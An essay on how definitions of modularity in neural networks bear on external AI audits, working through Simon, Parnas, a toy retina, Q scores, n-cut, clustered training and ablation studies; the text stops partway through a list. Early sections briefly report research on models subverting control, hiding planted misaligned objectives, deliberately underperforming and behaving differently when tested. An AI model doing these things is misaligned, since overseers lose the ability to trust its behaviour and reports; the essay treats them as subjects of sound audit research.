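# Which kind of modularity makes an AI system easier to audit

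## What an auditor needs from a component

A modular system has parts that people can deal with separately. A programmer, for example, can correct one routine without reading all the others. Outside inspectors have begun to examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their work would be much easier if they could examine one part at a time. Whether they can depends on what "separately" means. Researchers have defined it in several ways that are not equivalent: by how densely parts connect, by what each part does, by whether a change to one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and by what each part guarantees to the parts it connects to.

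Here a module is a part of a system that someone proposes to study separately, and a definition of modularity specifies what makes such a part a good unit of study. In an audit, someone other than the builder examines whether a system has stated properties.

### Neural networks

Most current AI systems run on artificial neural networks, which consist of units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly and in which direction one unit influences another. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the connection's weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation: a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as pixel brightness or numbers that encode text, later layers process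 the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations change with the input.

A training algorithm sets a model's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs on a large set of examples. Because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the finished network comes without a list of its parts.

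Single units of a neural network make poor components for an audit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that networks squeeze many concepts into a limited number of units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may spread over many units. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks split the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test it against the network's actual behaviour, often by changing internal values. If the test fails, they revise the hypothesis or the split. An auditor who wants to work component by component also has to start by proposing what the components are.

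### What an audit tries to establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Under the paper's definition, an audit of a leading AI company includes both and draws on information the company does not publish.

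Some of the claims an auditor has to check are very strong. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is concerned with subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally, and the company would detect reasoning that led towards it. Spot checks can support the last two claims but cannot prove them, because one covers every occasion of internal use and the other covers occasions that have not arisen.

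Tests of behaviour have a mixed record even on narrower questions. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced the term "alignment audit", which *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes as an investigation into whether "a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives". They planted such an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three did, according to *AuditBench* (2026). In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

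Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its replies. In June 2026 the evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote interface. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and a variant it called "railfree", and required METR to get its approval for the published account.

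Auditors gained somewhat more access that autumn. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of its models, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the terms looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that six companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, written in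 September 2026, says that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

Six auditors with four months cannot examine everything about a large model. They would like to divide the work, and engineers have long thought about how to do that.

### Why engineers divide systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will have nearly the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the temperature will be nearly uniform throughout the building.

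Simon called systems of this kind nearly decomposable. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. In a matrix of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, all the large values fall into square blocks, one per room, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through their aggregate behavior. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

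Dividing a complex thing into modules also makes it quicker to build. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers make watches of about 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the second watchmaker takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to an auditor's problem. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will go through half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The click lets the burglar solve each dial without regard to the other nine, so the number of tries adds up across dials instead of multiplying.

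Simon's account gives little guidance on where a designer should draw the boundaries between modules. Parnas (1972) addressed that question in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small indexing program as his example. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design gives each processing step (input, rotation, alphabetising and output) its own module. Parnas preferred a design in which each module hides one design decision from the others, a principle he called information hiding. If a programmer changes how the program stores lines in memory, every module in the first design has to change, but only the storage module has to change in the second.

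An auditor wants to be able to study a system one module at a time, which is one of the benefits Parnas expected from modules. The step-by-step division does not allow this, because its output module reads tables that make sense only to someone who also understands the input, rotation and alphabetising modules. The layers of a neural network are also steps of processing, so treating them as modules may cause the same problem.

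Parnas also noticed that the information-hiding version can involve more traffic between modules, because control switches among them so often that a naive implementation runs slowly. Someone who counted interactions might therefore choose the step-by-step version, even though the information-hiding version lets a reader understand one module while knowing less about the rest. The two versions could also be identical once assembled, with the division into modules surviving only in the design documents. A trained network usually has no such documents for its internal workings, so any modules would have to be found in the network itself.

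### A retina with eight pixels

A toy problem makes the auditor's stake in all this countable. An artificial retina has eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and each pixel is either on or off. A list settles in advance which of the sixteen possible four-pixel patterns count as an object. The network must output 1 if an object appears on the left AND on the right, and 0 otherwise. (Researchers have evolved networks on this task to study where modules come from.)

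An auditor who treats the network as a black box has 2^8 = 256 images to test. Suppose instead that the network consists of two detectors and a combiner. Each detector receives the four pixels on its side of the image and passes one bit to the combiner, which turns the two bits into the answer. The auditor then needs 16 checks for each detector and 4 for the combiner, or 36 in total.

These 36 checks establish as much as the 256. If L and R are the two halves of the image, the network computes c(d_left(L), d_right(R)). If d_left gives the correct bit for all sixteen values of L, and d_right does for all sixteen values of R, then the combiner c receives the correct pair of bits for every image. If the combiner also handles all four pairs correctly, the network is correct on every image.

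The argument fails if the left detector depends on anything besides L. Each right-hand pixel that affects the detector doubles the number of cases an auditor must check.

| Right pixels reaching the left detector | Checks on the left detector | Total checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 32 | 52 |
| 2 | 64 | 84 |
| 3 | 128 | 148 |
| 4 | 256 | 276 |

With one leaked bit the division is still worth having. With four it costs more than testing the whole network.

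The figure of 52 also holds only if the auditor has found the leak. An auditor who has not might run the sixteen left-hand patterns with the right-hand pixels switched off, see sixteen correct answers, and approve a detector that fails whenever a certain right-hand pixel is on. Showing by tests alone that the left detector ignores the right half would again take 256 runs, one for each combination of left and right patterns. Modularity therefore saves work only if the auditor has an easier way to show this. An auditor who can see the wiring, which black-box access does not allow, could check that every path from the right-hand pixels to the left detector contains a weight of zero, so that no signal can get through.

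The difference between checking the whole system and checking its parts grows quickly with size. Ten four-pixel detectors cover 40 pixels, so the sealed box has 2^40 cases, about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand checks a second, testing them all would take about 35 years. Checking part by part takes 10 × 16 checks for the detectors plus 2^10 for the combiner, or 1,184 in total, which takes little more than a second. Most of those checks are for the combiner. If the combiner is itself a chain of nine two-input AND gates, it needs 36 checks instead of 1,024, and the total falls to 196.

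Nobody can audit a language model by listing its inputs. The counts stand in for effort of any kind, including an auditor's hours.

### Five tests for a module

The figure of 36 depends on several assumptions. Auditors need to test any definition of modularity against each of them before relying on it.

1. The auditor can locate the part. Nobody can run sixteen patterns through the left detector without knowing which units and weights belong to it, or at least where to feed in values and where to read them out. A box on the builder's diagram is not enough, because the running system may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

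2. The auditor can state the part's job without describing the rest of the system. Checking requires an answer key. Suppose both detectors output their bits reversed, and the combiner outputs 1 only when it receives two zeros. The network is right on all 256 images, yet each detector looks wrong on all sixteen patterns to an auditor with the natural key. Here the repair is easy, since "0 means an object" is as clear a job as "1 means an object". A detector whose output made sense only in light of what the combiner went on to do with it would have no key of its own.

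3. Nothing bypasses the interface. The interface is the declared set of signals that pass between a module and everything else. A stray connection from the right-hand pixels is one way round it. A less visible one comes from the fact that activations are usually not bits. If the left detector outputs 0.91 for one object and 0.97 for another, the combiner may react to the difference, and four checks no longer cover what the combiner does.

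4. A result from isolated testing still holds in the assembled system. For the retina this follows from the tests above, because sixteen patterns are all there are. Larger parts allow only a sample, and then the rest of the system determines which inputs actually arrive. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat but enables harm inside software that chains many of its actions together. The test situation can itself act as an input. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be; the models' behaviour shifted, though only slightly on average. Engineers deal with part of this problem by writing contracts, statements of what a module guarantees about its outputs given stated assumptions about its inputs.

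5. The total effort falls. The total has to include the work of finding the parts, ruling out leaks and checking the combiner, as well as the checks on the parts themselves.

A proposed module can do well on some of these and badly on others. A detector may be easy to find, have an obvious job, and still leak. A division may also be sound but save the auditor no work, if nearly all the difficulty is in the combiner. Brundage and colleagues warn that component findings in general are prone to "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part and wrong about the risk. They want auditors to frame every such finding in relation to the company as a whole. Auditors can still examine a component, but anyone who says the result carries over has to show that it does.

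## Modularity as clusters of connections

In Simon's building, heat moves quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Researchers who look for modules in a neural network often apply the same idea to its connections. A network has structural modularity if its units form clusters, with many or strong connections inside each cluster and few or weak ones between clusters. Anyone with the weights can measure this without running the network, so the result does not depend on a choice of test inputs.

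### The Q score

Simply counting the connections inside groups would not work, because one group containing every unit would score 100%. In 2006 the physicist Mark Newman described a measure, the Q score, that corrects for this. It is the share of connections that lie inside groups, minus the share that would lie there if someone rewired the network at random but left each unit with as many incoming and outgoing connections as before. For connections that run in one direction,

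Q = Σ [ I/M − (S/M)(E/M) ]

The sum runs over the groups. M is the number of connections in the network. For each group, I is the number of connections inside it, S is the number that start in it, and E is the number that end in it (S and E both include I). The product is the chance that a randomly rewired connection both starts and ends in the group. If a single group contains everything, Q is 1 − 1 = 0. With g groups of equal size and no connections between them, Q reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups.

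Q can be calculated by hand for the eight-pixel retina. If each detector has two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit, its four pixels each connect to both hidden units, which both connect to the output unit. That makes 8 + 2 = 10 connections per detector. The two output units also connect to the combiner, a single unit, so there are M = 22 connections in total. The left detector has I = 10 connections inside it, S = 11 that start in it and E = 10 that end in it, so it contributes 10/22 − (11/22)(10/22) = 0.227. The right detector contributes the same. The combiner contributes nothing because no connection starts there, so Q is about 0.45.

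Now suppose some right-hand pixels feed into the left detector, each through one stray connection to a hidden unit. The table lists Q and the number of checks an auditor would need.

| Stray connections | Q | Total checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 148 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 276 |

With four connections between groups, checking the parts takes more work than testing the whole network, yet Q is still 0.32. Q depends on the share of connections that cross between groups, while the auditor's work depends on how many outside signals can reach the module. In a network with a million connections, adding one more between groups would barely change Q but could double the number of cases to check.

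### The normalised cut

In its basic form, Q counts a connection of weight 0.001 the same as one of weight 5. That is a problem for most trained networks, because nearly every possible connection has some weight and a plain count finds no clusters. The normalised cut, or n-cut, uses the absolute size of each weight instead:

n-cut = Σ W(group, rest) / vol(group)

W is the total weight of the connections that cross the group's boundary. The volume, vol, is the total weight of the connections attached to the group's units, with each internal connection counted twice because both its ends are in the group. Each term ranges from 0, when none of the group's connections cross the boundary, to 1, when all of them do. A low n-cut therefore means the groups are well separated.

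If every weight in the retina example is 1 and the combiner is in the right-hand group, the left group has 10 internal connections and 1 that crosses between the groups, so its volume is 21. The right group has 11 internal connections and the same crossing connection, so its volume is 23. The n-cut is 1/21 + 1/23, or about 0.09.

The groups are obvious in the retina, but a large network has too many possible divisions to try them all. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan et al., 2020) uses an approximate method called spectral clustering. It gives each unit k coordinates, chosen so that strongly connected units end up close together, and then sorts the points into k clusters. The coordinates come from the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the absolute weight between every pair of units and D is a diagonal matrix of each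 unit's total weight.

### Early evidence from trained networks

Filan and colleagues tested whether training produces clusters without being designed to. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify small images, then pruned 90% of the weights. They divided each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They repeated the experiment with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step.

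| Training images | Networks more clustered than all 320 copies | The same, with dropout | Mean n-cut, without dropout | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |

All three sets of trained and pruned networks were more clustered than untrained networks, whose n-cuts were between 2.3 and 2.45. Comparing each network with shuffled copies of itself is a stricter test, because pruning alone lowers the n-cut. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout failed this test, and five of the ten were less clustered than every one of their shuffled copies.

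The researchers also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Most networks that could not learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Each network that memorised a smaller set of 3,000 noise images was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies, but only after pruning. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning something, not from the training algorithm alone. In 2021 the group replaced this paper with a fuller one that reached the same general conclusion about trained and random networks.

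The absolute n-cut values matter more to an auditor than how they compare with those of the shuffled copies. Dividing an n-cut by four, the number of clusters, gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leads outside it. That share is 47% for the clothing networks and 50% for their shuffled copies. The difference is statistically clear, but nobody could check a module in isolation when nearly half its connection weight leads elsewhere. Filan and colleagues described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

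### What the weights leave out

Even a much lower n-cut would be hard to interpret, because two networks that behave identically can have different scores.

Neither measure uses the biases, the constants that units add to their sums. Suppose a right-hand pixel connects with weight 1 to a hidden unit whose bias is −10, and the unit's inputs can never raise its sum above zero. The unit always outputs zero, so the pixel has no effect through it, but the connection still counts in full. Connections can also cancel, as when a pixel reaches the left detector through two hidden units that always have the same activation and whose outgoing weights are +1 and −1. The n-cut adds absolute values, so it counts both routes as strong.

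Those two errors make a network look more entangled than it is. A third problem can make it look less entangled than it is, which is worse for an auditor. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs and bias if it is positive and zero otherwise. If someone multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant c, its output is also multiplied by c. If they then divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes the same function, but its n-cut can be very different.

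The retina with one stray connection shows how large the effect can be. With every weight equal to 1, two connections cross between the groups: the stray one and the left detector's proper output. The n-cut is 2/22 + 2/24, or 0.174. We can then divide the incoming weights and bias of the hidden unit that receives the stray connection by 100, and multiply its outgoing weight by 100, without changing how much the leaked pixel affects the detector. The crossing weight falls from 2 to 1.01, the left group's volume rises from 22 to about 211, and the n-cut drops to 0.049. The version with no leak has an n-cut of 0.091, so the leaky network now looks more modular than the clean one.

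An auditor can fix a convention before measuring, such as rescaling every hidden unit until its incoming weights have a total size of 1. Networks that differ only by rescaling then get identical scores. But a different convention would give different scores, and I doubt anything in the network's behaviour could show which one is right. Rescaling doesn't change the unweighted Q score, because it never turns a zero weight into a non-zero one and the score treats all non-zero weights alike. The drawback is that the score ignores how large those weights are.

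### When there is no path at all

The structure of a network's connections guarantees independence in one case. If no path of non-zero weights leads from a right-hand pixel to the left detector in the retina network, that pixel cannot affect the detector on any image, including untested ones. This holds regardless of biases, cancellation or rescaling, and an auditor could confirm it from the wiring.

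The guarantee fails if the weights are small but not zero, because a later weight may amplify the signal that a small one passes on. In the rescaled retina, the stray connection has a weight of 0.01, but the next weight on its path is 100. An auditor could multiply the absolute weights along each path from the pixel to the detector and add up the products. Since a ReLU unit never enlarges a change in its summed input, the total is an upper limit on how much the detector's output can change when the pixel changes by 1. For the stray path, the product is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as before the rescaling.

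That limit is sound, but it is usually too loose to help with large networks. An unpruned network with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 4.3 billion paths from each pixel to each output, and the calculation treats their effects as if they all had the same sign. Complete gaps are also rare in the systems auditors care most about. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers read, so paths lead from almost every part to almost every later part.

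### Whether clusters have separate functions

Clusters that leak might still be useful if each did a different job. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network in which this division of work should have been easy. It has two groups of 100 units, with every possible connection inside each group and an adjustable number between them. Each group sees an image of one handwritten digit. Which of the two digits the network must output depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

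The Q score of this network follows from one number, the fraction p of possible cross-connections that are present. If each group has n units, there are 2n² connections inside the groups and 2pn² between them. The share inside is

2n² / (2n² + 2pn²) = 1/(1 + p)

Under random rewiring, a connection has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 of lying entirely in the first group and the same chance of lying in the second, so the expected share inside is 1/2. Subtracting gives

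Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

For groups of 100 units, the formula gives these values:

| Fraction of cross-connections present (p) | Connections each way | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | just under 0.50 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation, or how much a group serves one digit and not the other, in three ways. They retrained a group's final connections, behind a bottleneck of five units, to name each digit. They compared a group's activations across pairs of images that shared a digit. They also searched for the 5% of weights most useful for naming a digit and recorded which group those weights lay in. The first two measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than about 100 connections ran each way between the groups. The third rose earlier,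 but only slightly until Q passed about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which they count as a high degree of structural modularity, the groups showed little or no specialisation.

A hundred connections are a lot for a task that needs one bit, even if they are few next to 10,000, because each can carry a graded value at several time steps. Q doesn't show the number of connections because it measures a proportion. Two groups of 1,000 units with the same Q of 0.49 would have about 10,000 connections in each direction.

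The final version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), uses smaller groups of 25 units in its main experiment. It replaces two of the three measures, and one of the new ones uses ablation, removing a part to see what the network can no longer do. Specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4, which for groups of this size means fewer than about 70 connections between the groups in each direction, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

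The most specialised 25-unit networks were also the worst at the task as a whole. When very few cross-connections remained, they reached only about 60% accuracy, slightly above chance, according to the supplement to the October 2024 preprint of the final version. Accuracy improved as the groups exchanged more information. The 100-unit networks of 2021 did not have this problem, so larger groups may be one way to avoid the trade-off.

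The two versions draw different lessons. In 2021 the researchers concluded that imposing structural modularity is enough to produce separate functions, provided it is extreme. By 2025 their conclusion was that it gives no such guarantee in general. They had varied much more by then, and found that specialisation depended on several other conditions:

- The digits had to be separable. When the two images tended to show the same digit, specialisation did not emerge.
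- Resources had to be scarce. Groups specialised when they had few units or few connections between them.
- The wiring of the inputs mattered. Groups that each saw only their own digit specialised more than groups that both saw both digits.

The number of cross-connections had the most influence on specialisation when the groups had separate inputs. When both groups received both digits, group size mattered most, because a group specialised once it had too few units to recognise two digits by itself.

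A high Q score was poor evidence that the groups did different things, even though conditions were very favourable to clusters, with separable sub-tasks and almost nothing to communicate. However, the networks were small, with two groups and a simple task. Béna and Goodman also point out that Q may not be the best measure of structure, and a different measure could predict specialisation better.

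### Training a network to form clusters

If ordinary training leaves a network entangled, a developer can reward clusters directly. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, did this with a measure they call clusterability. For the weights W between two layers,

C = (sum of W² over connections inside clusters) / (sum of W² over all connections)

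C is 1 if no connections cross between clusters. Unlike Q, it does not subtract the value expected by chance, which is about 1/k for k equal clusters, so readers have to make that comparison themselves. C has the advantage of changing smoothly as the weights change, so a training algorithm can increase it step by step.

The researchers first measured ordinary networks, using a form of spectral clustering to try to find the best groups. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had C = 0.6 when split in two, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 when split in two. When split in four, it scored 0.24, no better than the chance value of 0.25.

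They then added clusterability to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task loss − λC

Here λ sets how much task performance the developer is willing to give up for cleaner clusters. Starting from the clusters the algorithm had found brought no lasting benefit, so the researchers divided each layer into equal blocks before training and let the network adapt to them. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m reached C = 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo a prime perfectly, and all its components became fully clustered.

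A C of 0.98 can make clusters seem more separate than they are, because C squares the weights and small ones therefore add very little to it. With two equal clusters, a typical weight between clusters at that value is still about 14% as large as a typical weight inside a cluster. C also has the same rescaling problem as the n-cut.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits, which give an auditor less to read. A circuit here is the part of the network that remains after an automated procedure removes every connection that does not help recognise a given label. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one. Golechha and colleagues also argue that a clustered layer can represent far fewer features. They reason that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its number of units, so four blocks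 of 16 units have far fewer such directions than one block of 64. The tradeoff is that the network becomes somewhat less able to express complicated functions.

The paper's claims about specialisation changed between versions. The earlier version reports that clusters specialise in particular labels. The researchers switched clusters off by setting their activations to zero, and found that one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. Those results came from the clustered network. Arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network might also matter more for some labels, so the test is whether clustered training produces more specialisation than ordinary training does. The later version keeps the finding of smaller circuits and reports no extra specialisation.

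An experiment on GPT-2 small, an older language model, suggests that clusters of connections can overlap in what they do. The researchers fine-tuned the model with four clusters and then left only one cluster on at a time. No single cluster was enough for about 30% of the examples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. The lower figure is not evidence that the clusters divided up the work, because for many examples three of the four each gave the right answer alone. The rest of the model, which the researchers left running, may also have been able to handle many of these examples with little help from any cluster.

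In the small transformer, too, the training rearranged the connections without giving the network a new way of solving the problem. Its internal number patterns closely resembled those that other researchers had found in ordinary networks trained on modular addition, which indicates that it had learned the same algorithm.

### Clusters and the five tests

The main advantage of clusters is that they are easy to locate. An algorithm can list the units in each cluster from the weights alone, and a developer who trains a network to form clusters knows in advance which units belong to each. The auditor still has to choose how many clusters to look for, and rescaling the weights can change which clusters the algorithm finds.

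Clusters do worst on having a job that an auditor can state. Q, n-cut and C don't account for what the inputs mean or what the outputs should be, so they provide no standard for checking what a cluster does. An auditor would have to work out the cluster's job by some other method, and the experiments above give little reason to expect that each cluster has its own job.

Once an auditor has drawn a boundary around a cluster, they can use the weights to list every connection that crosses it. If they declare all of these connections to be the interface, nothing can bypass it, but the interface may be far too wide to check. Even at Q = 0.49, the two 100-unit groups exchanged about 100 graded values each way, where a designer would have used one bit.

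Findings from testing a cluster in isolation carry over to normal use only if there is no path between it and the other clusters. Otherwise, isolating it may change what it does. In the final version of Béna and Goodman's paper, specialisation in densely linked groups dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, and with noisy images it kept falling afterwards. When only one digit was visible, both groups came to represent that digit. Testing one group while the other received no digit would therefore reveal behaviour that disappears in normal use.

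Finding clusters takes little effort compared with the work that follows, and the smaller circuits in clustered networks reduce that work. Ruling out leaks between clusters takes the most effort, and a high modularity score does not guarantee that there are none. An auditor with a few months could reasonably use clusters to decide where to look first, and use missing paths to rule out some influences conclusively.

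## Modularity as separate functions

An auditor cannot tell what a cluster does from its connections alone, so many researchers instead define modules by their effect on behaviour. A network has functional modularity if different parts serve different sub-tasks, so that damage to one part impairs only its sub-task. If a model's ability to write malware depended on one such part, an auditor could study that part closely, or remove it and check that the model loses the ability.

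### Selective, necessary, sufficient

People who say that part of a network is "for" a task may mean that the part is selective, necessary or sufficient. A selective part's activation varies mainly with that task. If the part is necessary, the network fails at the task without it. If it is sufficient, the network can still do the task when researchers disable everything else. Each claim needs its own experiment, since one can be true of a part when another is not.

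Selectivity is the easiest to measure, because it only requires recording activations, but it doesn't imply necessity. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten small networks to report whichever of two noisy signals, motion or colour, a cue indicated. One direction in the activations (a weighted combination of neurons) accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, and another for 76% of the variance in colour strength. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the networks did not depend on that copy of the information.

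A part can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it, just as every program on a computer needs the power supply. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises this objection to a 2024 search for "language neurons" by AlKhamissi and colleagues. They picked the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that setting them to zero harmed the model. However, some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and a search for large differences tends to pick them. Even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance, so the harm may have had little to do with language specifically.

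To test sufficiency, Hanna and colleagues look for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do a task while the rest of the model runs on misleading input. They score it by

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit running on the real input, and m_∅ is the performance when everything runs on the misleading input. They took the smallest circuit with F of at least 0.85 for each of ten tasks in five language models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making verbs agree with subjects, and five concerned content, such as recalling a capital city.

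If the models had a module for linguistic form, circuits for the five form tasks should share many connections. The median overlap between these circuits was only 15% of the connections in either circuit, compared with 11% between circuits for form and content tasks. Yet circuits for form tasks did better on other form tasks than on content tasks. Whether form has its own module therefore depends on whether researchers compare the circuits' connections or their performance on other tasks.

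A module that can do a task alone isn't always necessary for it either. In the clustered GPT-2 model described earlier, three of the four clusters could often each produce the right answer alone, so the model could have lost any one of them and still answered correctly.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem with the brain, and inferred how it divides its work from what patients could no longer do after an injury. Suppose a patient can still understand speech but can barely produce it. Production and comprehension may rely on different parts of the brain, or production may be harder, so that any damage affects it first. A second patient with the opposite pattern rules out the simple version of the second explanation, because the two tasks cannot each be harder than the other. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation, in which removing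 part A impairs task A but not task B, and removing part B does the reverse.

Researchers can choose which parts of a neural network to damage, and some have used clinical language tests to study the effects. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares damage to a transformer's two main kinds of component. Damage to feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, led to vague or formulaic output that drifted from the prompt. Damage to attention, which moves information between positions, caused different symptoms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for distinct language functions but also finds the deficits from damaging them "highly entangled". Different symptoms are weaker evidence of separate functions than a double dissociation, in which each kind of damage impairs one function but spares the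 other.

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the ablated part's output. In the eight-pixel retina, the combiner outputs 1 only if both detectors do. If a researcher sets the left detector's output to 0, the network outputs 0 for every image. Setting the right detector's output to 0 has the same effect, so a perfectly modular network shows no dissociation. But if the researcher sets the left detector's output to 1, the network's output is correct for the right half of the image and doesn't depend on the left half. Doing the same to the right detector reverses the pattern.

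### What drives a unit and what it affects

Even without removing anything, researchers can group units that seem to do similar work. They first have to decide what counts as similar. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, contrast upstream measures, which compare what drives two units, with downstream measures, which compare what the units affect. They used two of each:

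- upstream: whether the units' activations rise and fall together across inputs, and whether the units are sensitive to the same small changes in an input;
- downstream: whether the units have similar effects on the last layer, and how far one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other's activation.

Each of the four measures had a normalised and an unnormalised version, making eight in total. Lange and colleagues applied them to more than 300 networks trained on handwritten digits. They grouped the units in each layer by maximising a Q score computed from similarities between units instead of connections.

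The eight measures did not agree as broadly as expected. The upstream measures mostly agreed about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it doesn't show that training had formed modules. Training did bring the two families into slightly closer agreement.

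The retina example suggests how upstream and downstream measures can group the same units differently. Units in the left and right detectors respond to different pixels, so an upstream measure separates them. They all act on a single output, so a downstream measure may group them together. An auditor could correctly describe what activates a group of units and still be wrong about what the group does to the output.

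Lange and colleagues also expected dropout to lower the modularity score, but the score rose. The networks responded to losing random units during training by forming groups of nearly identical units. This may explain why dropout made connections more clustered in the pruned networks described earlier. A group of near-copies gets a high score without having a separate function in any useful sense, and removing one copy may change nothing because the others remain. Dropout's effect was much smaller in wider networks. Lange and colleagues add that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, and that the two families might agree better on more structured tasks.

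### Modules that no neuron belongs to

All the groupings so far assign whole neurons to modules. Saha and colleagues argue that this can miss functions that are separate in the network's activations but spread across the same neurons.

Suppose task A depends on a quantity a, and task B on a quantity b. If one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, removing either neuron damages both tasks. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that carries only a and another that carries only b, so a researcher can remove either quantity alone. If the activations are instead a + b and b, no rotation separates a and b, because the directions that carry them are not at right angles. Subtracting the second activation from the first still recovers a.

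Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three nested levels. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix, z = Qh (this Q has nothing to do with the Q score), and split the result into a subspace for task A, a subspace for task B and a residual for everything else. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

- Separate neurons: Q may only reorder the neurons.
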